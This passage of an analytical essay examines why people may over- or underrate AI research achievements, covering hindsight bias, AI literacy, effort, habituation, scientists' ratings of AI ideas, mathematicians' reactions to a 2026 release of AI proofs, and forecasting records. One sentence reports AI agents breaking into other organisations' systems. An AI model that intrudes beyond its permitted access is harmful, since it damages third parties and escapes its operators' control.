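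Millet and colleagues think these people are protecting a worldview that AI has threatened. But anyone who sincerely believes that machines cannot be creative will call a machine's painting uncreative, whether or not they feel threatened. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* notes that the reason for the lower ratings remained unknown, and that all the participants came from two Western countries. To test the threat explanation properly, researchers would have to randomly vary how threatened participants feel and see whether their ratings of the art change.

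Feeling threatened does not always make people hostile. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) used videos to persuade some people that robots could have conscious minds and others that they could not. The first group saw robots as a greater threat to human distinctiveness, with an average rating of 5.06, compared with 4.08 in the second group. Yet the first group expected to feel more comfortable in a shop or restaurant staffed by robots.

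Other experiments have found that humanlike machines do not always make humans seem more special. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that people who saw a robot with social and emotional abilities came to see humans as less human. According to PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, the effect reversed when the researchers described the robot as having superhuman abilities, such as X-ray vision. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that revealing who had designed a computer game did not make buyers value human designs more.

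The wish to defend human uniqueness may well affect how people rate AI research, but nobody seems to have shown that it does. Santoro and Monin's result held up across their own experiments, all run before ChatGPT made such systems familiar. If the motive does affect judgements of research, it could also make people overrate human work, such as an unfinished human proof presented alongside an AI one.

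### Hindsight

Hindsight bias doesn't require people to feel threatened. If people hear that AI has solved a problem and come to believe they had expected it, they will think they have learnt little from the result.

Baruch Fischhoff's classic experiment, reported in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (1975), began the modern study of hindsight bias. People read a description of a historical or clinical event that could have ended in four ways. A "Before" group read only the description. Four "After" groups also read a sentence presenting one of the endings as true, a different one for each group. Only one ending had really happened, so three of the four groups received a false one. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been.

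People who had read an ending thought it was more likely than the Before group did, even when the ending was false. So the effect can't be explained by the real outcome being easy to foresee.

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated it with 890 people and found an average standardised effect of 0.60, which is fairly large. Two more recent teams, which also looked at depressive symptoms, failed to replicate Fischhoff's result in 2024 and 2025. But researchers have found hindsight bias in hundreds of other studies, including studies of medical diagnosis and terrorist attacks, so these failures cast more doubt on one procedure than on the bias itself.

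*On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977) reports the experiment most relevant to AI, because its participants judged scientific results. They all read how some experiments worked. Some then learnt the results, while others considered the same results only as possibilities. Those who knew the results found them less surprising and thought them more likely to recur if somebody repeated the experiment. Chen and colleagues successfully replicated this study too, with 608 people and an average effect of 0.40, which is larger than the average penalty for an AI label on creative writing.

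None of these experiments was about AI, but applying this one to a newly announced AI discovery is only a small extrapolation. Readers may underrate the discovery because it no longer surprises them, and they may also trust it too much because they overestimate the chance that it will hold up. A reader could make both mistakes about a new drug by calling it an obvious thing for AI to find and forgetting how many promising drugs fail in larger trials.

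Enthusiasts can make the same mistake about their own foresight. The forum post *Hindsight bias* points out that we test a model of the world by how much probability it assigned to what happened, and that people tend to remember assigning a higher probability than they did. Someone who expected AI to improve generally may later remember predicting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and may trust her next prediction too much.

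Still, it is sometimes right to conclude that an event was more likely than it seemed beforehand. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue, and replacing each ball after drawing it. After two red and two blue balls, the chance that the next will be blue is 50 per cent. If it is blue, the urn probably contains more blue balls than we thought, so we should raise our estimate of how likely that draw was to be blue. If every mixture was equally likely at the start, the new estimate is 57 per cent. Similarly, someone who sees AI solve a problem can reasonably conclude that the problem was more within its reach than she had believed, but she would be wrong to think that she had believed this all along.

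### Knowing how it works

If Turing was right that understanding a machine makes it seem less intelligent, people who know more about AI should be harder to impress. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) provides the best evidence on this, although it studied willingness to use AI, not opinions of its achievements.

Researchers measured *AI literacy*, or factual knowledge of AI, with multiple-choice tests. In one study, 1,006 Americans took a 25-question test and then said whether they would prefer a person or an AI system to do tasks such as inventing a recipe or a funny story. On a scale of 1 to 7, their preference for AI was about 0.1 points lower for each additional correct answer, or about one point lower for every ten.

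Tully and colleagues asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with new AI products, and all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

People with lower knowledge scores were also more likely to agree with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry." This sense of magic accounted for between a tenth and a third of the relationship between knowledge and willingness to use AI. In another study of 1,000 people, those who knew less also felt more awe, and magic and awe together seemed to explain more of that relationship.

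But in that study, people who knew more about AI rated it as more capable of tasks such as composing a song or piloting a plane, even though they felt less awe. A mathematician who isn't excited by an AI proof may therefore think more highly of what AI can do than a journalist who is amazed by it.

The kind of task also matters. In their last study, Tully and colleagues randomly assigned people to consider either tasks that seem to require distinctively human traits or tasks that do not. People who knew less about AI were more willing to use it for tasks that seem to require human traits, but less willing to use it for the others. Most people would probably say that proving a theorem doesn't require distinctively human traits, since it depends on logic. If so, the loss of magic may explain unenthusiastic reactions to an AI poem better than it explains unenthusiastic reactions to an AI proof.

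Tully and colleagues found the basic pattern in seven studies, six of them preregistered and one a comparison of 27 countries. This is good evidence, though it all comes from one team. The main weakness is that the researchers measured participants' knowledge of AI instead of varying it experimentally. People who do well on the AI test also know more about other subjects, such as history and biology. The relationship held after the researchers adjusted for this general knowledge, but people with more AI literacy could still differ in unmeasured ways. To test whether an explanation causes discounting, researchers would need to explain a system's methods to a random half of their participants and see whether those people rated its results lower.

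The same mechanism could also lead people to overrate AI, since those who see magic in a program may credit it with powers it lacks, as ELIZA's users did. The American Marketing Association's *Those who know less about AI are more likely to adopt it* (2025) warns that advertising AI as magical may have this effect. Tully and colleagues' data do not show such overrating, because the people who found AI most magical also thought it less capable.

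### Effort

In *The Effort Heuristic*, Kruger and colleagues (2004) proposed that people use effort as a shortcut for judging quality. Participants rated a poem or painting more highly when they believed it had taken longer to make. The effect was stronger when quality was hard to judge.

Later evidence supports only part of this. In *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) found the effect again when they repeated the experiment with paintings, but not the one with a poem. A revised version of the poem experiment gave mixed results.

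If the heuristic applies to AI, people should rate its work lower because it seems to come easily. The closest test used paintings labelled as the work of either a human or an AI. According to a report carried by Nordot, people liked paintings more when the label named a human and they thought the work had taken more effort. The researchers could choose the label, but participants judged the effort themselves, so someone who already liked a painting may have assumed that the artist worked hard on it.

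No experiment seems to have varied how much effort people are told went into an AI research result. Specialists might be less influenced by effort than other people, because they have better ways to judge the work. Mathematicians also rarely think less of a theorem because its discoverer was quick, and a short proof of an old problem can make a young mathematician famous. Newspaper readers who cannot follow the proof may rely more on how long it took.

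Some information about effort is relevant. Many people tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century, which is good evidence that it was hard, however quickly Claude found a proof. The time the successful solver took is better evidence of its speed, and of how many other problems it might solve, than of the problem's difficulty. A reader who calls the proof minor because a machine found it quickly is using evidence about the solver to judge the problem.

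The heuristic can also make AI results look better than they are. Alpöge's first proof of the Riemann hypothesis had millions of lines of code, which suggests enormous labour, but the later versions did not need most of them.

### Habituation and memorable errors

*Habituation* means reacting less to something as it becomes familiar. Someone who was amazed by the first AI proof might be unimpressed by the fiftieth, even if the fiftieth was harder. This is a plausible explanation for how people responded to the hundreds of results released in October 2026, but no experiment seems to have tested it.

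In their SPSP summary, Santoro and Monin ask whether people will get used to advances in AI and stop adjusting their idea of what it means to be human. Monin told Simmons in 2023 that the effect was probably growing, because people were hearing about new achievements all the time. Repeating the experiment today could help settle whether habituation has weakened the effect or a growing sense of threat has strengthened it, though the list of traits that AI lacks would need revising first.

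People are often right to be less excited by a new AI result, because a success they already expected should hardly change their view of AI. But earlier successes in other fields should not change their view of how hard this particular problem was. Researchers could describe the same AI result to two groups, after telling one group about 20 earlier successes in other fields. They could then ask both groups how hard the problem was and how much the result taught them about AI. It would be reasonable for the group that heard about the earlier successes to report learning less, but rating the problem as easier would suggest habituation.

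People may also get used to AI's mistakes. A doctor who has often seen a chatbot invent references may stop being alarmed, and so think better of the chatbot than she should.

Mistakes that people remember can have the opposite effect, as the experiments on algorithm aversion showed. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes two preregistered experiments on whether bad conduct by one AI system affects people's opinions of other AI systems. Participants read invented stories in which an AI or human assistant behaved badly at work. In the first experiment, this lowered their moral opinion of assistants of the same kind, whether AI or human. In the second, the assistant had a name and the researchers asked about AIs or humans in general. Participants still held the bad conduct against AIs as a group, but no longer against humans.

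Those stories were about morals, and a good moral reputation does not make a proof correct. If people generalise about competence in the same way, a mistake by one company's chatbot could make them doubt another company's results. Such doubt would be partly fair before anyone has checked a result, because systems built in similar ways may share weaknesses, but much less fair afterwards. Memorable successes could also mislead people. Someone who has heard about the Riemann proof might conclude that AI must also be good at diagnosing her illness.

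### The missing experiment

In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the writer claims that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman, in intelligence. He may be right, but we can't go back and ask them. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) gives two possible reasons why people replaced tests of intelligence after machines passed them. People may have wanted to keep machines out, or they may have come to understand intelligence better. We could distinguish these explanations more easily if we knew what the same people had said before and after each result.

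Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes. After the visits, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered their estimates as closer to what had happened than they really were.

A similar study of AI could ask specialists to rate the importance of possible results in their own field, such as a proof of a named conjecture with a stated amount of human help. The specialists would also estimate how likely each result was and say what would justify changing their rating. After some of the results had been achieved, the researchers would ask for new ratings without showing the specialists their old ones, and then ask what they remembered of their first answers.

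To separate the mechanisms, the researchers would need to vary what they told the specialists about each result, using results the specialists had not already read about. For example, they could tell only a random half of the specialists how the AI system worked, or how long it had taken. How the two groups' judgements differed would depend on which mechanism was responsible.

| Mechanism | What the answers should show |
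|---|---|
| Defence of human uniqueness | Ratings fall for results by AI, but not for comparable results by people |
| Hindsight | People remember having thought the result more likely than they did |
| Knowing how it works | Ratings fall further among those who hear an explanation |
| Effort | Ratings fall further among those who hear that the work was quick |
| Habituation | Ratings of difficulty fall as other successes accumulate |
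| Memorable errors | Ratings fall after a mistake by an unrelated system |

Such a study would need fewer people than a similar label experiment because it would compare each specialist's first and second ratings. If AI results lowered ratings by as much as the AI label does for creative writing, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.6, about 110 specialists would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the overall fall. The label experiment would need about 540. Testing each mechanism separately would require more specialists.

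Recording a standard might also make people stick to it, so the researchers would need another group who gave only the later ratings. If that group rated the results lower than the group who recorded standards did, recording a standard would itself have reduced discounting.

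## How scientists rate and receive AI work in their own fields

Several research teams have asked scientists to judge AI-generated ideas or papers on questions the scientists had worked on themselves. None of these studies randomly varied whether specialists believed a discovery came from a person or an AI, but they are closer to the judgements in dispute than ratings of poems are. Scientists have also described their reactions to real AI results in letters and essays. These writers chose to speak up, and many had a career or reputation at stake.

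### Rating AI ideas about one's own paper

The largest rating study is by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They collected 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and used an AI model to extract the puzzle behind each paper. In one example, the puzzle was why borrowers repay loans more reliably when a whole group is liable for each member's debt. The human researchers hypothesized that group members watch and pressure each other. Bao, Wu and colleagues gave other AI models the puzzle and some background, but not the human hypothesis, and had them propose their own.

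The team invited 112,101 authors to rate five AI hypotheses about their own paper. Of these, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. They rated, on scales of 1 to 9, how novel each hypothesis was, how easy it would be to test, how likely it was to be true, and how likely they would be to study it for a new paper.

The scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, and the survey included a warning that some might be "intentionally weak". The study shows what made them prefer one AI idea to another, but it can't show whether the AI label lowered their ratings, because they gave no comparable ratings to other people's ideas.

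Willingness to study an idea rose most with its rated chance of being true. It rose by 0.31 points for each extra point on that scale, compared with 0.13 for testability and 0.12 for novelty. A biologist who may spend a year on an experiment has good reason to choose one that will probably work. If she turns down a surprising idea from an AI, she may be avoiding a risk she would also avoid with a colleague's idea.

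Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own hypotheses, even among ideas they considered equally good. Bao and colleagues call this the strongest influence on willingness, but that ranking depends on the units. Their similarity measure has a maximum of 1, and an increase of 0.1 was associated with only 0.13 more points of willingness. The preference may be practical rather than vain, because someone who has already built the equipment to test one hypothesis can often test a similar one cheaply.

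All 26 models in the study, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek R1, date from 2025 or earlier, so the title's claim about "contemporary AI" was already too broad when the paper appeared in June 2026. The claim that AI lacks imagination also rests partly on the narrow finding that every model was less likely than people to propose that two things are unrelated. The study's findings about scientists' preferences will probably stay true for longer than its findings about the models.

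People who dislike AI may also have ignored the invitation. Bao and colleagues found that those who answered resembled those who didn't in age, citations and past use of AI, but the two groups may still have differed in attitude. Some recipients sent hostile replies and others offered to collaborate. An earlier study, *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), had the same weakness. It collected 4,451 ratings from 110 research group leaders of how interesting they found AI-generated ideas. Some of the ideas combined concepts that a program predicted would attract many citations. The leaders found these slightly less interesting than ideas built from random combinations, though the evidence for a difference was weak.

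### Seniority

Bao and colleagues found that senior scientists were less willing to take up AI ideas. They measured seniority mainly by a scientist's citations per year, compared with others in the same field. On average, the most cited scientists were only 0.16 points less willing than the least cited ones on a nine-point scale. The gap was about half a point in the social sciences and 0.06 points in biology.

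Senior scientists were less interested than junior scientists in working on the AI's ideas, but they did not rate the ideas as clearly less novel, testable or likely to be true. Their lower interest may have little to do with AI, since a professor with a full laboratory and many ideas of her own has less room for anyone else's. To find out, researchers would have to offer the same professors ideas from students.

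The paper describes the scepticism of senior social scientists as "earned", because the AI ideas in their field were the weakest. Weak ideas can explain why social scientists as a group were unenthusiastic, but not the gap between senior and junior scientists, because Bao and colleagues had already adjusted for how good each person thought the ideas were.

Seniority can shape a field even if nobody judges newcomers unfairly. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active. The scientists' collaborators published less in the affected fields, while other researchers published about 8 per cent more, and these outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the eminent scientists had enough control over journals or grants to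 block rivals, so outsiders seem to have stayed away mainly because they were reluctant to challenge a leader.

If AI ideas spread in a similar way, junior researchers and outsiders will adopt them first, and the leaders' slowness will be weak evidence about the ideas' quality. But the outsiders in that study had decided for themselves that a field was worth entering, whereas scientists who are emailed a hypothesis by a survey team have made no such decision about it.

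### Blind ratings before and after the work

Reviewers can't mark an idea down for coming from AI if they don't know that it did. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ideas from 49 specialists in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. An AI model rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small test, experts trying to tell the rewritten AI proposals from the human ones were right only half the time, no better than guessing.

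The 79 expert reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. The overall scores, 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones, were too close to show that either set was better. The 49 specialists who wrote the human ideas may not have offered their best work, since 37 of them thought of their idea on the spot. On average, the specialists placed their idea in the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas, only slightly above their usual standard.

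In this study, the overall score correlated with novelty and excitement but hardly at all with feasibility. Bao and colleagues found that novelty mattered much less. The results most likely differ because the blind reviewers were judging proposals without having to consider carrying them out, and an expert can admire an AI's idea but still be unwilling to spend a year on it.

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. The team assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics and did not allow substantial changes to the proposed method. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. Then 58 new reviewers rated the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

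| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The overall score for the human ideas fell by 0.6 points once reviewers saw real results, which gives a baseline for how much a score tends to fall at that stage. The score for the AI ideas fell by 2.0 points. Prejudice against AI can't explain the difference, because the reviewers didn't know which ideas were the AI's. The AI ideas turned out worse than their proposals had suggested, so anyone impressed by the 2024 study was right to lower their estimate.

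Human ideas finished ahead on all four measures, but with only 43 projects the final differences could be due to chance, so they don't establish that human ideas are better. Both studies also used a model from 2024.

### Papers graded by people who had answered the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model on whole papers. They found two research teams with unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received each team's research question, six days, $3,000 of computing credit from Anthropic, and extra computing power for experiments. The human authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

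They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both papers got 2 out of 4 for significance. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as substantial findings.

The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on a different approach to the same question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that either fact could have made the graders harsh, but their records suggest that this wasn't the main reason for the low scores. The AI reviewers that the agents consulted never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds of revision, and they raised many of the same problems as the human graders. Both papers also broke the conference's formatting rules. One grader gave an agent 3 out of 4 for originality, which suggests that the grader wasn't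 hostile to everything about the work.

The study would be more convincing if the graders had also judged a human team's attempt at the same question, without knowing whether each paper came from people or AI. Two papers are also too few to show how often agents fail. But it was clear from the start that a paper good enough for a top conference would count as a success. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, got similar results, and plan to test newer models. If the newer models succeed, readers who cite the two rejections as evidence of AI's limits should change their minds.

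The failures are compatible with AI's success in mathematics, where problems come with a clear statement of what would solve them. The agents were given an open-ended question and had to decide for themselves when they had answered it.

### How often experts disagree anyway

Experts disagree more than outsiders may expect about the importance of ordinary human research. Kirgis and colleagues describe how NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

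Bao and colleagues looked at reviews of 26,731 conference submissions. When one reviewer preferred one paper to another, a second reviewer agreed only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Agreement was even lower in the 2024 study of research ideas, perhaps because the reviewers had no results to look at. So when one mathematician calls an AI proof major and another calls it minor, ordinary disagreement between reviewers could explain it. A bias against AI would show up as consistently lower ratings for AI work than for comparable human work.

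### What mathematicians wrote in October 2026

Two days after OpenAI's mass release of 6 October, Proofs and Prompts began publishing mathematicians' reactions. The hosts asked for gut feelings and printed names without affiliations or career stages, so readers can't easily compare junior and senior mathematicians. The mathematicians wrote about the importance of the results, but also about credit, understanding and jobs.

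Several mathematicians rated the results very highly. Tim Santens had thought one result, on the zeros of the zeta function, was "complete science fiction". Henry Wilton listed three solved problems that he cared a lot about and said there were at least ten more. Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that the zeta function result would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics.

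Roman Sauer found a technique he had used in his own papers in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He had more reason than most to call the solutions derivative, yet he called them "deeply creative". Wilton complained that OpenAI's models had learnt to reason from work that mathematicians had made available for free. He may well be right that this is unfair, but unfairness over credit doesn't make the results less important.

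Nicholas Williams wrote that the end goal must always be human understanding, and that mathematicians would need time to digest the papers. Human understanding was also a theme of "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", an open letter that 28 Fields Medal winners had published in September, after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the letter warned that companies were using open problems to test their models, which could shut down lines of inquiry too early without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 other people in the field later signed it.

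The letter's argument assumes that the problems are valuable, so it doesn't support calling their solutions minor. The argument can also be tested. If AI solutions shut down lines of inquiry, fewer people should publish on the topics of the 372 solved problems over the next few years than on similar topics where AI solved nothing. More people might publish instead, because a proof that nobody understands gives mathematicians something new to explain. The number of signatures shows that the worry is common, but we don't know how many people read the letter and disagreed.

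Henry Bradford worried most that bright young people would no longer have enough reason to spend the years it takes to learn to do original mathematics. Williams was sad that solving problems might no longer set mathematicians apart.

These fears make sense only if AI is very good at mathematics. Wilton compared the release to a tsunami but also thought that many of the solved problems mattered. That counts against the idea that people play down AI when they feel threatened, which predicts that the most worried mathematicians would give the lowest ratings. Xiaolei Wu, though, had come across people who said that the solved problems in their own fields were unimportant. Before October, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* described reactions that ranged from shrugs to an existential crisis. The published statements show that a mathematician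 can feel threatened and still rate the results highly, but we can't tell from them which reaction is more common, because mathematicians who shrugged at the release had little reason to write in.

### Boundary-work and resistance to discovery

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term *boundary-work* for the way scientists describe science to set it apart from rival activities. His main example was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed that science was practical and based on observation when he compared it with religion, but theoretical and pursued for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. Both descriptions helped scientists win public support or protect their independence. Gieryn didn't conclude that Tyndall was lying, because science is both practical and theoretical.

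Williams writes that mathematicians "do more than just solve open problems" and must also think about what the good conjectures should be. This looks like boundary-work, but it is also true, and mathematicians were saying similar things long before AI could prove theorems. Researchers could test whether mathematicians now describe their work differently by comparing what the same people said about their achievements in grant applications before and after 2025. If the earlier applications stress solved problems and the later ones stress understanding, mathematicians have moved the boundary, perhaps for good reasons.

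Sauer warned colleagues not to retreat to whatever they currently regard as the human part of mathematics, because that would leave them with a shrinking role. He wanted them to expand their idea of what a mathematician does.

AI companies can do boundary-work too. They gain from defining mathematics as solving listed problems, because a model that solves hundreds of them would then already be a great mathematician. Since mathematicians likewise gain from a broader definition, we can't settle which definition is better by asking who benefits.

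Another sociologist, Bernard Barber, collected cases of scientists rejecting good work in *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* (1961), including one that resembles an accidental label experiment. In 1886 Lord Rayleigh, a leading physicist, submitted a paper to the British Association for the Advancement of Science, but his name was missing from it. The committee took it for the work of a crank and turned it down. When the members learnt who had written it, they decided it had merit.

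Barber traced scientists' resistance to discoveries to several causes, including attachment to existing theories and methods, the low professional standing of some discoverers, and older scientists' opposition to younger ones. An AI system has no professional standing of its own, so his account suggests that scientists might undervalue its work. But his cases are famous because the rejected work turned out to be good. He didn't count the many bad papers that committees were right to reject, so we can't use his examples to estimate how likely a rejected claim is to be true. Barber also warned that finding resistance in science doesn't show that scientists are more closed-minded than other people.

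### What laboratories gain from large claims

AI companies have a reason to exaggerate. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic turned hard mathematics into "an unusual form of marketing". OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars on computing power to run its most advanced model on the Millennium Prize Problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them.

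In September 2026 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender published an essay warning readers not to be fooled by that summer's AI hype. The Japanese version is *主張：「超知能」近づく？* (Gebru and Bender, 2026). They argue that experts who examined AI companies' claims found the mathematics less novel than it had seemed, and that incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems were security failures. They say phrases such as "rogue model" let companies blame their products for the companies' own negligence.

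The point about blame is good, but it doesn't settle how capable the models are. If a company leaves a door unlocked and its AI agents walk through, the company is responsible, but the agents may still have shown skill in what they did next. The point about novelty applies only to the results that experts have checked. The essay appeared before the October release, so a critic who wants to dismiss the October results needs evidence about them in particular. Critics can also profit from their position. Bender co-wrote the book *The AI Con*, and two members of Kirgis's team, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, wrote *AI Snake Oil*.

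None of these interests shows that anyone's argument is wrong. They matter most when we have to take someone's word for something. We hardly need to trust OpenAI about a proof that independent programs have checked, but we depend on it much more when it decides which successes to announce.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten mathematical problems and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Like Gary Marcus, the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't reported its failures. If it had tried 100 problems at that price and solved only these ten, each solution would have cost up to $20,000 with the failures included.

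OpenAI disclosed more in October, when it said that it had posed about 4,000 problems to its agents and that they had solved 372, about 9 per cent. According to Hindustan Times, an average solution took as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with one of the company's public models. If the failed attempts took equally long, each solved problem took the equivalent of about 32 hours, which is still very little for a problem that specialists had failed to solve. But the company didn't say which problems its agents had failed to solve. It published the agents' reasoning for only ten of the solved problems, and computer-checkable proofs for only 127. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the agents mostly solved the easier problems.

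Kirgis and colleagues give an example from outside mathematics. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. The 81-page document that describes GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities and risks doesn't mention this. The claim may still be true, but readers have little evidence for it besides the advertisement.

Companies can also test their systems in ways that make success more likely. Kirgis and colleagues note that AI-generated papers are cheap to produce, so a company can submit many to conferences and report only the acceptances. Sakana, the Japanese company behind the "AI scientist", was more transparent. It disclosed that it had submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop in 2025 and that one had scored above the acceptance threshold.

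People can exaggerate without meaning to. The Decoder reported that after OpenAI's mistaken announcement about the Erdős problems in 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that the company had fallen for its own hype. People who work on a product all day and own shares in the company may sincerely overrate the product, and mathematicians may sincerely underrate it.

Enthusiasts outside the companies overstate results too. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) passes on an AI-generated list of possible uses for the October results, including fusion research and safety checks on self-driving cars. Scott Aaronson, who was at least as excited about the release, knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. The newsletter is more careful about a new method for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers behind most AI computing, noting that nobody has yet found a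 case where the method is faster in practice.

One of the strongest statements about the October release came from a researcher at Anthropic, a rival company, who called it "obviously the most significant moment in mathematical history". He wasn't simply advertising his employer, so his praise seems more trustworthy than praise from the company behind the release. But it isn't fully independent, because both companies benefit when investors and customers believe that AI is transforming research.

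## Forecasts made before the results

People who are unimpressed by a new AI result often say they always expected it. The best check on this claim is a forecast they recorded beforehand. A useful forecast gives a probability, a date and rules for deciding whether the event has happened, so that anyone can score it, whether the forecaster is a sceptic or an enthusiast.

People can also record in advance how much a result would mean to them. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't just be AGI. As Patel recalls in *Grant Sanderson*, a later interview, Sanderson answered that it would be another benchmark, not an "aha" moment. Sanderson could therefore be unimpressed by the gold medal of July 2025 without having lowered his view of what it meant. Patel's question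 implied that gold would mean more, a view he has since openly given up, with good reason, since the systems that won gold still could not do many ordinary jobs.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For a 10 per cent forecast of an event that happened, the score is

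(0.1 − 1)² = 0.81

If the event had not happened, the score would have been 0.01. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time.

A good forecaster can score 0.81 on a single event, even though the worst possible score is 1. Someone who gives 10 per cent to each of ten events should expect about one of them to happen. If one does, she scores 0.81 once and 0.01 nine times, for an average of 0.09. For comparison, *AI forecasting in 2026* lists average scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the AI model GPT-4.5.

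Such averages depend heavily on the questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions ask whether the sun will rise, so we can only compare forecasters who answered the same questions.

A single miss is also weak evidence about who is the better forecaster. If one person gave an event a 10 per cent chance, another gave it 40 per cent, and it happened, the likelihood ratio in favour of the second person is only 4. Showing that someone is consistently too cautious takes a series of misses in the same direction.

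Superforecasters deserve some initial trust. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted those 60 days away. But they earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, which may be poor preparation for predicting a new technology several years ahead.

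### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

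The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group of forecasters had given to what AI later achieved. By mid-2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
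| The score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because language models improved faster than expected and this affected all four. The errors in the table are therefore closer to one large error than to four separate ones, but both groups erred in the same direction. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four occurring, and the specialists' figures about 1 in 500.

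Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. The specialists' greater optimism made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

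Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose a lot. A forecaster can therefore have a good overall record in this tournament and still have been badly wrong about AI.

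### The expert panel

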